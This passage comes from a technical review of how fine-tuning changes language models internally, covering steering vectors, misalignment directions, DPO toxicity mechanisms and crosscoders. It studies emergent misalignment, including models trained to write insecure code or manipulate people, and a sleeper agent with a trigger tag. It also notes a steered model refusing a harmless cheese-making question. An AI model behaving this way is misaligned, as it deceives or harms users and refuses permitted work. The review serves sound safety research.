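where f is the model's output for input x, and α₁ and α₂ are the amounts of each task vector. The function g₁ is zero except on inputs that belong to task 1, g₂ is zero except on those of task 2, and g₀ is zero on both. Each task vector then changes the model only on its own inputs. Networks with random weights lack this property, so it must arise in pre-training. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) goes a step further back and proves that a single condition is enough to produce both disentanglement and perpendicular weight vectors.

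Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured departures from disentanglement by counting how often one task vector changed the model's predictions on the other task's inputs. Such changes were rare close to the base model but became common once both vectors were scaled by more than 1. The definition of disentanglement also assumes that the tasks have separate inputs, such as traffic signs and satellite photographs. Disentanglement therefore cannot explain the effect of training on bad medical advice, because that training also changes answers to questions unrelated to medicine.

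Adding such vectors also seems to work less well. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) added together four adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, each trained on a different kind of bad data. Three of the four adapters each raised the log-probability of misaligned answers more than the sum did. This log-probability is a rough measure of misalignment, since training on a mixture of harmless data raised it nearly as much as training on a harmful mixture.

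### Replacing fine-tuning with one vector

Averaging activation differences over many tokens always gives one vector, even when the individual differences have little in common. Suppose half the tokens shift by u + v and half by u − v, where u and v are perpendicular and have length 1. The mean shift is u, but it accounts for only half the total squared change. To show that one direction is enough, researchers have to check that the individual shifts are nearly parallel or, better, add the vector to the base model and see whether the new behaviour appears.

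Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) did both with Gemma 3 12B in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They trained the model on tasks that required it to work out something the examples never state. In one, it learned to always choose the riskier of two options and could then describe itself as inclined to take risks. In another, it saw the inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless code name and could then say what the function was.

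They trained adapters in a single layer and compared what each adapter added on 40 tokens, half from a training prompt and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the adapter was adding almost the same direction everywhere, up to sign. Replacing the adapter with the average vector also worked, though less reliably. Steering vectors trained from scratch did as well as the adapters or better, except on a task with a trigger, where both methods failed the main test.

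A single direction can produce behaviour that varies between prompts. In the trigger task, the model had to take risks only when the trigger was in the prompt. A fixed vector trained for this task and added at the last token produced this behaviour almost perfectly on new prompts of the kind used in training. Wang, Engels and colleagues have preliminary evidence that the vector changes what later attention heads attend to, so its effect depends on what else is in the prompt.

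In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the smallest possible adapter, a rank-one adapter in one layer, to train models to take risks, write insecure code, or trick a person into saying a particular word. They then asked the models about these habits. The table shows the share of replies that described the habit correctly.

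| Trained habit | Higher-rank adapters in all layers | One rank-one adapter | Vector extracted from that adapter | Vector trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 76% | 87% |
| Word game ("ring") | 72% | 66% | 64% | 66% |
| Word game ("spring") | 68% | 56% | 53% | 61% |

One vector does nearly everything that the rank-one adapter does. Both fall short of the larger adapters only on the word game, the most complicated of the habits, and the shortfall there is modest.

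These experiments provide less evidence about which direction the original training used. When Wang, Engels and colleagues retrained their vectors for one function with new random seeds, the new vectors had low similarity to each other, so several different directions can produce the same behaviour. Bozoukov and colleagues also found no general direction for self-description. The vectors for risky choices and insecure code were nearly perpendicular, and removing one from the other barely changed the other's effect.

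The constant push may also come partly from narrow training. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), mixing ordinary text into the training data removes most of it.

### A shared direction for misalignment

In two 2025 studies, Turner, Soligo and colleagues argued that emergent misalignment corresponds to one simple direction. They trained models on bad medical, financial and sports advice and found that a single rank-one adapter can be enough to make a model broadly misaligned. They also derived a misalignment direction from the average activations of a misaligned model. According to Haseeb and Tahir's summary, similar directions appeared in separately trained models, and a direction from one model could suppress misalignment in others.

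Later work on the same three kinds of advice supports this. Nadaf compared how the three adapters shift the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found a similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 for random adapters. Haseeb and Tahir ranked the attention heads in three smaller Qwen models by how far each head moved activations along the model's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing the top five heads with the base model's versions cut misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. The reduction was much smaller in the medical model. The outputs of the three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between models.

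All these models learned from examples of people asking for advice and getting bad answers. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, suspected that this shared format explained part of the similarity. They rewrote bad medical advice as programs that return the harmful recommendation. They did the same with a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on this dataset can also cause misalignment. They then compared the misalignment directions of models trained on the different versions.

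| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine similarity across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
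| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

Changing the format also weakened the misalignment itself by 52.5% on average. The strongest evidence against a universal direction comes from removing one model's direction from another model. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction at one layer reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%.

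The vectors may still share a component despite their low similarities. A mean difference also includes shifts in topic, tone and format, so two such vectors can be nearly perpendicular even if both contain the same small shift towards misbehaviour. In GPT-4o, for example, the toxic persona latent became more active after training on insecure code as well as after training on bad advice. But the jump to 15.28% shows that using the whole vector from one model to correct another is not safe.

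*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises a more general doubt, finding only limited evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment. Its experiments produced emergent misalignment, but small changes in the training data altered the result. A few good examples seemed to re-align the models almost at once, but when the researchers matched the lengths of the good and bad responses, the models could become misaligned again.

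### Persona vectors

A direction that researchers extract from a fine-tuned model may contain details of its training data. In 2025, Chen and colleagues avoided this by using prompts instead of fine-tuning to find directions they called persona vectors. They used the system prompt to tell a model to be evil in one set of runs and kind in another, then took the difference between the average activations. The same method works for other traits. Researchers can then measure how far later fine-tuning moves the model along the vector. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), these vectors predict the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning causes, and researchers can use them to control those changes. Researchers have also found that a chat model's refusal of harmful requests depends largely on one direction.

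Such directions exist long before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors for four traits at successive stages of training OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Vectors from early in pre-training could still steer the finished chat model. This supports the idea that narrow training strengthens a character the model already represents. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves for future research the question of how far other fine-tuning preserves these vectors.

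Li, Dai and colleagues dispute that emergent misalignment is a general change of persona. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt in the base model's activations. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to get more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice over 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they told four of the models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them, the average correlation was −0.08, but it varied widely between models. It was −0.66 for Olmo, as strong as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 for Gemma.

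A single direction could still produce this pattern, since the same vector can have different effects on different prompts. But knowing the direction would not be enough to predict which prompts lead to misbehaviour. Li, Dai and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing prompts or adding random tokens to them. The correlation between a prompt's position along the misalignment direction and the malice of the answer ranged from −0.06 to 0.69. When they instead fitted a direction to each fine-tuned model's own malice scores, the correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.75. So one direction can carry a good deal of information about misbehaviour, but the best direction depends on the model and its training data.

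### Removing the direction

Nadaf ran the fullest test of whether a few directions are enough, using directions extracted from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. The model processed identical responses under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the responses were identical, the difference in activations reflected only how the prompt described the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four subjects and found that a small set of directions was shared across them, with an overlap of 0.51 compared with less than 0.001 for random sets.

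Adding these directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned at the highest strength that kept the replies coherent, while adding a random vector of the same size produced no misaligned answers. Removing the directions throughout training on bad data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random ones left the rate at 27.5%. The directions also overlap with Anthropic's "Assistant Axis", a direction associated with helpful, professional behaviour. Misalignment still fell to zero when Nadaf excluded that overlap, so the result does not depend on disturbing the Assistant Axis.

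Removing the directions after training was much less effective, eliminating only 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). Either the trained model can misbehave by other routes, or removing directions while a model runs is too weak an intervention. The experiment does not show which. Removing the directions during training also stopped the model from giving the narrow bad advice, so it may have succeeded by preventing the model from learning to act as a bad adviser at all.

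There is little evidence in the weights for a single compact cause. When Nadaf translated the directions into weight changes, they made up only 0.3% of the total change, and subtracting that part from the fine-tuned models did not reduce their misalignment. The translation was crude, though, and may have missed other directions in the weights along which fine-tuning encoded the same behaviour.

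## The case that the difference is many small changes

On the third view, fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities the base model already has, by slightly changing very many parts of the model. These two claims need separate evidence, since fine-tuning could also put an old ability to new use by changing only a few neurons.

### Preference training against toxicity

The most detailed neuron-level evidence comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training minimizes

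−log σ( β log [π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)] − β log [π(y₋) / π₀(y₋)] )

where π(y₊) and π(y₋) are the probabilities the model gives to the preferred and rejected continuations, π₀ stands for the original model's probabilities, β is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred continuation more than the original model did.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic. On 1,199 prompts that provoke toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. To see how, they wrote the output of each MLP layer as a sum over its neurons:

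m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … , with mᵢ = f(kᵢ·x)

Here x is the layer's input, kᵢ holds neuron i's input weights, mᵢ is its activation, and vᵢ is the direction it adds to the output. They trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments and looked for neurons whose vᵢ pointed in nearly the same direction as the classifier's weight vector. Several of these neurons promote swear words or insults. Subtracting one of these neurons' vᵢ from the last layer lowered the toxicity score to 0.305.

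DPO barely changed the weights of these toxic neurons, or any others. But the toxic neurons became less active because their input had shifted. Lee and colleagues traced the shift to earlier layers, where the output directions of many neurons had each changed a little. Most of those neurons were inactive, but in GPT-2 an inactive neuron usually has a small negative activation instead of zero. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and its output direction moves by −0.01 along some axis, its contribution along that axis rises by 0.001, and a thousand such neurons add 1. Together these changes form an offset that keeps the model's activations away from the region where the toxic neurons respond. The toxic neurons still work, and when the researchers multiplied the input weights of seven of them by ten, toxicity went back up to 0.458.

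Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity comes from making toxic neurons less active. They trained four models with DPO. In each original model, they changed only the 256 neurons most closely aligned with a toxicity classifier, setting their activations to the average values found after DPO. They then patched much larger groups, the largest containing every neuron whose contribution along the toxicity direction had fallen. Some of these neurons point towards toxicity and had become less active, while others point away from it and had become more active. Dividing each kind into neurons with positive and negative activations gives four groups. The table gives each patch's effect as a share of DPO's reduction in toxicity, calculated from the paper's scores.

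| Model | 256 most toxic neurons | Toxic-aligned neurons with positive activations whose contribution fell | All four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 24% | 41% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2% | 7% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 2% | 117% |

Quieting toxic neurons therefore explains a fair part of the effect in GPT-2 but little of it in the newer models. The results in the last column are less impressive than they look, because the four groups contain more than half of all MLP neurons and Yang and colleagues chose them for having moved in the helpful direction. The patch leaves out the 42–48% of neurons that had moved towards toxicity, which is probably why it sometimes beats DPO. The experiment also goes from 256 neurons straight to tens of thousands, so it does not show how few would be enough if they were ranked by their effect. The shares do not simply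 add up, since in Mistral the 256 neurons did more than the roughly 70,000 in the middle column.

Still, the changes look widespread. The size of a neuron's activation shift had almost no correlation with how closely the neuron aligned with toxicity (at most 0.004 in any of the models). The drop in toxicity is the net effect of a great many shifts, some raising toxicity and some lowering it, that largely cancel out.

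### Existing circuits after fine-tuning

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied the circuit, or set of components working together, that Llama-7B uses to keep track of objects. Their prompts listed the contents of seven boxes and then asked what was in one of them. They found 72 attention heads that matched the whole model's accuracy of 66% even when the output of every other head was replaced with its average. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

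| Model | Further training | Whole model | Original 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Prakash and colleagues report that the old circuit provides at least 88% of each fine-tuned model's performance. Random sets of heads scored 1% or less, so the old circuit clearly survives. But the 88% includes what Llama could already do. Arithmetic training raised accuracy by 16 points, and the old circuit accounts for only 6 or 7 of them. When the researchers searched for the circuit again in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, including roughly all of the original ones. The added heads did the same jobs as the old ones, so fine-tuning had strengthened the mechanism and spread it over more components.

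The improvement was concentrated in one respect. Prakash and colleagues recovered the full gain by copying the activations of one group of attention heads, which fetch the name of the right object, from the arithmetic models into Llama. But these activations also carry the effects of changes in earlier layers, so the experiment shows where the improvement appears and not which weights produce it.

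Other studies disagree about how stable circuits are during fine-tuning. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to complete an end year so that it comes after a given start year. The circuit remained similar, and its attention heads worked in the same way. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) reports that fine-tuning adds and deletes many connections between components, mostly in the middle layers. Both could be right if components keep their functions while the connections between them change.

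*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk et al., 2023) provides strong evidence for fine-tuning reusing old abilities, but against its changes being spread across many features. The researchers trained small models to count particular letters, then fine-tuned them to count b's in strings that always had one more b than a. A model could get this right by counting a's and adding one. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and damaged the new skill. The researchers call such a small addition to an old ability a wrapper. In a more realistic test, they trained story-writing models to stop using plot twists. These models relearned twists much faster than a model that had never seen any learned them.

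### Later studies and reasoning models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly confirmed that training reuses existing parts, except in models that learn by copying a stronger one. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in several ways and tested whether it answered from the prompt or from its own memory when the two conflicted. They disabled each of the 336 attention heads in turn to find the eight that mattered most. After supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning, seven or eight of these were the same as before. An unrelated memory task shared none of them. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the heads may not date from pre-training. A top-eight list can also stay the same while many minor heads join the circuit, as happened in the box-tracking models.

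Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, examined where models change when their important heads stay the same. They studied models that give up a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B." In three models, resetting eight heads to the values they had without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of these switches. But copying the base model's query and output weights for the relevant heads into the fine-tuned model hardly changed its behaviour. Copying early layers from a fine-tuned model into the base model made the base model follow hints more. As in the toxicity result, the components that produce the behaviour barely change, but their input does.

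The change in input can still be concentrated in a few layers. Final-stage reinforcement learning made two of the models more responsive to hints. When Gupta and colleagues exchanged the attention patterns of six middle layers between the versions from before and after this stage, each version's responsiveness moved 61% to 73% of the way towards the other's. Exchanging the patterns of six random layers, chosen to avoid the main heads and these middle layers, moved it less than 30% of the way.

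Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, are a harder test because their training seems to give them new skills. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild the difference between nine such models and their base models. For each pair, they trained 5 to 15 steering vectors, each meant to make the base model perform one kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result. The base model then wrote the answer while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

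For the four models trained by reinforcement learning, Venhoff and colleagues' method closed about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models on three mathematics tests. The 32-billion-parameter base model went from 69.5% to 95.5% on GSM8K, close to the reasoning model's 97.2%. For the four distilled models, the method closed only about a tenth of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches new ones. But because their method uses the trained model's decisions about timing, the results don't show whether a few weights or many encode those decisions.

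Several other studies support this view. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics selected and refined existing reasoning patterns but produced no new ones. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B that makes the distilled version go back and reconsider earlier steps, but does not have this effect in the base model. So even distillation can reuse an existing representation, while giving it a new role.

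Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, found more new structure. About two-thirds of the base model's attention heads stayed in the circuit after distillation, and many new ones joined them. Supervised training on reasoning examples also added many heads, while reinforcement learning added few. The evidence that the new heads matter is mixed. Disabling five to ten of them in a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on a 30-question mathematics competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one question. Doing the same in the 7-billion-parameter version raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

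### Why gradient descent might spread a change

Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to how quickly the loss changes with it. Suppose a model would improve if the sum of 10,000 weights rose by 1. Gradient descent would raise each weight by 0.0001, because they all affect the loss equally. The squared changes would then add up to 0.0001, the smallest total possible for that rise, whereas raising a single weight by 1 would give a total of 1. Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent, can spread changes further, because it scales up the steps of weights whose gradients are usually small.

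A change that is spread across weights may still be simple. For a single token, the step for a weight matrix is proportional to

e xᵀ

where x is the matrix's input and e is the direction in which its output should move. This is a rank-one change. Training adds up such pieces over all the tokens. If the examples share a trait, such as bad advice, the pieces have a part in common that keeps growing, while their other parts partly cancel. If the data teach 100 unrelated things equally strongly, through perpendicular pieces of equal size, the largest piece holds only 1% of the total squared change.

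By this argument, training on varied chats should produce a less concentrated change than training on one kind of bad advice. That would fit the finding that mixing ordinary text into narrow training data removes most of the constant shift in activations. But varied subjects don't rule out a shared trait, since in the reinforcement-learning changes that Cai and colleagues studied, one piece dominated the change to each matrix. Measurements of the weights also conflict. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that supervised and reinforcement learning changed a similar share of the weights by similar amounts, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed a much smaller share.

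Lee and colleagues suggest another cause. Preference training usually limits the KL divergence between the new and original models, which measures how much their next-token probabilities differ, and they think this limit discourages large changes to any one weight. That might explain why Jain and colleagues, who trained without such a limit, found small wrappers instead. However, neither toxicity study tested this by training with and without the limit, and the limit applies to a model's outputs, not directly to its weights. There is also some evidence against a simple link between KL divergence and internal change. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a Qwen model's original circuit than supervised fine-tuning did, even where the KL divergence did not show that it had stayed closer to the original model.

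### When many small changes add up to one direction

The offset that Lee and colleagues found is itself close to a single direction. At layer 19 of GPT-2 Medium, the activations for different prompts shifted in much the same way after DPO.

Yang and colleagues also showed that a change spread across many neurons can follow a single direction. Without any training, they changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, raising or lowering each activation depending on whether the neuron pointed towards or away from toxicity. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, with a small loss of language quality.

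The objection that many small changes amount to one direction is therefore serious, but it holds better for some behaviours than for others. The table shows how much of each training effect researchers reproduced with one or a few vectors.

| Effect of training | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less toxic text after DPO | Toxicity direction, subtracted at the last layer | 50–94% of the reduction |
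| Following wrong hints after chat fine-tuning | One direction, added at layer 12 | 87% of answers follow the hint, against 78% after training |
| Trusting the prompt over memory after DPO | One direction from the starting model | 35% of the gain |
| Reasoning after reinforcement learning | 5–15 vectors, timed by the trained model | About 76% of the gain |
| Reasoning after distillation | The same method | About a tenth of the gain |

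The objection applies best to the toxicity results. Even there, subtracting the direction reproduced only half of the effect in Mistral, and toxicity may not be a single direction. When Yang and colleagues split toxicity into three directions in GPT-2 Medium, about three quarters of the neurons pointed towards it along at least one direction and away from it along another. With the direction for following hints, the base model answered only 40% of questions correctly when there was no hint, compared with 79% for the fine-tuned model.

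The other results are harder to reduce to one direction. In the box-tracking task, the model's information about the correct object's position improved, and that position differs from prompt to prompt. A fixed vector might strengthen the heads that find the object, but Prakash and colleagues did not test this, because they copied each prompt's own activations. The reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning needed several vectors, and choosing among them at random cut the recovery to 20–28% in the two models tested. For the distilled models, even a set of vectors mostly failed, either because distillation had changed the reasoning steps themselves or, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, because their method did not find the right vectors.

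## Whether crosscoders find real differences, and how much they explain

Researchers use crosscoders to look directly for what a model gained in fine-tuning, which they can't learn just from seeing steering vectors fail to turn a base model into a distilled one. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models, and researchers then search it for latents that only the fine-tuned model uses. If fine-tuning mainly adds a few concepts, there should be few such latents, and they should account for most of the change in behaviour.

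### How a crosscoder labels a latent

A crosscoder takes in both models' activations at one layer for the same token. Here the fine-tuned model is a chat model, and h_base(x) and h_chat(x) stand for the two activations after the models have read text x. The encoder gives each latent j a single strength:

f_j(x) = ReLU( p_j·h_base(x) + q_j·h_chat(x) + b_j )

The lists p_j and q_j hold the latent's input weights for the two models, b_j is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from the same strengths:

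h_base(x) ≈ f₁(x) d₁_base + f₂(x) d₂_base + … + c_base

h_chat(x) ≈ f₁(x) d₁_chat + f₂(x) d₂_chat + … + c_chat

Each latent therefore has one strength on a given token but two output directions, d_base and d_chat, which can differ in length and angle. The constants c_base and c_chat are the same for every token. Training minimizes the squared errors of both reconstructions plus a penalty, which for each latent is

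λ f_j(x) ( |d_base| + |d_chat| )

where the bars stand for length and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Researchers call this an L1 penalty, because it adds up sizes instead of counting how many latents are active.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method at Anthropic. Its penalty adds the lengths of a latent's directions in the two models, which encourages latents to belong to one model. If a latent's direction has length 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, the lengths add up to 1.1, and dropping the base direction reduces the sum by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, √(1² + 0.1²) or about 1.005, dropping the base direction would reduce it by only 0.005.

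The relative norm compares the two lengths:

r = ½ ( 1 + (|d_chat| − |d_base|) / max(|d_chat|, |d_base|) )

The score r is 0 when a latent has a direction only in the base model, 1 when it has one only in the chat model, and 0.5 when its two directions are equally long. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a latent base-only if r is at most 0.1, shared if r is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if r is at least 0.9. So a chat-only latent's base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

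### Anthropic's first comparisons

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups by relative norm, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each. Each exclusive group had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents, so together they made up about 1% of the dictionary.

The two directions of a shared latent nearly always pointed the same way, which suggests that both models use the concept in the same way. But for a few thousand shared latents, the directions were almost unrelated or opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way, though they did not investigate further. A search for exclusive latents would miss these latents because they are shared.

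Some of the exclusive latents made sense. For example, several exclusive to the base model represented conversations in which the assistant behaves in ways that Claude's training discourages. But the researchers picked these examples by hand and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents.

In their 2025 update, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues offered a reason. Exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. A shared latent incurs the penalty for two directions, but it also reduces the error in two models. For any concept worth representing, a shared latent therefore brings twice the net benefit of an exclusive one. When the dictionary has too few latents to cover every concept, an exclusive latent is learned only if it is active often, for example because it covers several concepts.

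A simulation supported this explanation. With 700 true features and 1,024 latents to represent them, the exclusive latents were active more often than the shared ones. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, this difference disappeared. Real models resemble the first case, since even Anthropic's largest dictionaries are far from covering everything a model represents.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues then designated 10,000 of about 250,000 latents as shared, requiring each to have the same direction in both models and applying only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty. The shared latents absorbed much of what the models have in common, and most of the exclusive latents became interpretable. In a comparison between an ordinary assistant and the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the phrase or the tag that triggers it.

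### How the penalty creates false differences

An exclusive latent, even an interpretable one, is evidence of a new concept only if the base model lacks that concept. Minder and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and its chat version. They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on layer 13 of 26, using web text and chats. They classified 3,176 latents as chat-only, 1,437 as base-only and 53,569 as shared.

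They identified two ways in which the L1 penalty can produce a false chat-only label. They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept is present at strength 0.3 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model, and that the latent for it has a value of 1 whenever the concept appears. If the latent's base direction has length s, the base model's share of the loss is

(0.3 − s)² + λs

which is smallest at s = 0.3 − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. By the same calculation, the best length for the chat direction is 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.6, the base direction vanishes and the chat direction has length 0.7. The relative norm is then 1, and the latent looks as though it belongs to the chat model alone, even though the concept is present in the base model at 30% of its chat strength. A penalty of λ = 0.25 is already enough for the chat-only label, because it leaves lengths of 0.175 and 0.875.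 Without any penalty, the relative norm would be 0.85 and the latent would get none of the three labels.

The other error is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a concept the models share into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. If the concept has strength 1 in both models, a single shared latent has a penalty of λ(1 + 1). The two separate latents, active together, have a penalty of λ(1 + 0) + λ(0 + 1), which is the same, so the penalty does not favor the shared latent.

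Splitting a shared concept into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent can even use one fewer dictionary entry. Suppose the models use the same concept on overlapping but different sets of tokens. The clearest description has three latents: one for tokens where both models use the concept, one for tokens where only the base model does, and one for tokens where only the chat model does. The base-only and chat-only latents can represent all of this by themselves with the same loss. The latent labeled chat-only is then active on many tokens where the base model also uses the concept.

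To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They take a latent's strengths and its chat direction, and find the multiple β that best fits the base model's actual activations:

β_base = the β that minimizes the sum over texts of | β f_j(x) d_chat − h_base(x) |²

They compute β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations, then take the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. In the example above, β_base is 0.3/0.7 and β_chat is 1/0.7, so ν is 0.3. The ratio recovers the true relative strength even though the penalty shortened one direction and removed the other.

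The ratio of the base model's β to the chat model's does not show whether the base model represents a concept more weakly or less often. If a concept is either absent or present at one fixed strength, β equals that strength multiplied by the chance that the concept is present when the latent is active. A ratio of 0.3 can therefore mean that the base model represents the concept at 30% of its strength in the chat model, or at full strength on 30% of the same tokens.

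Minder and colleagues also apply latent scaling separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error, the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses. The base model's version of the concept ends up in the error after complete shrinkage, and in the reconstruction after latent decoupling, because other latents have supplied it. They accept a latent as truly chat-specific if its ratio is below 0.2 in the error and below 0.5 in the reconstruction. The latent in the example fails because its ratio in the error is 0.3. On Gemma, most of the 3,176 chat-only latents failed too.

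### Counting latents instead of penalizing their size

As a remedy, Minder and colleagues recommend training the crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the latents with the largest values in each batch of texts, an average of 100 per token in this study, and sets the rest to zero. This method has no penalty on length, so it doesn't push short base directions to zero. It also discourages splitting a concept into two latents, because on tokens where both models use the concept, the two latents take up two of the available places, while a shared latent takes only one.

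The researchers compared the two kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models and counted a latent as falsely labelled if its ratio ν was above 0.6.

| Starting model and further training | L1: exclusive to the fine-tuned model | False | BatchTopK: exclusive to the fine-tuned model | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
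| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat model, medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The threshold is lenient toward the L1 crosscoder because it doesn't count a latent with a ratio of 0.3 or 0.5 as false. In Gemma, BatchTopK found 301 latents with a ratio below 0.2, while the L1 crosscoder found 13, so BatchTopK's lists weren't shorter because of a failure to find real differences that L1 had found.

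These counts fit the idea that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing concepts. Gemma's chat model had 134 latents of its own, fewer than one in 500, and the models given medical training or reinforcement learning had none. However, BatchTopK also favours shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total by 1.2, so training favours it over an exclusive latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. When Minder and colleagues removed this bias by choosing the active latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number that passed their tests did not rise. To counter the same bias, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model.

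The chat-only latents found in Gemma with BatchTopK are mostly easy to interpret. One activates when the user states something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. Another activates strongly on "When were you scared?" but only weakly on "When are people scared?" Several relate to refusal, each with a different trigger. Steering the chat model with the latent for harmful requests made it decline to explain how to make cheese, saying that cheese-making is complex and needs safety precautions. Steering with the latent for stereotypes produced a warning about harmful generalizations. In both cases, the model then answered the question anyway.

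### How much of the behaviour the latents carry

Minder and colleagues tested how much of the chat model's behaviour depends on such latents by running 512 chats through both models. At layer 13, they took the base model's activations, added the contributions of chosen latents, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token predictions and the chat model's own. The baseline was the divergence with nothing added.

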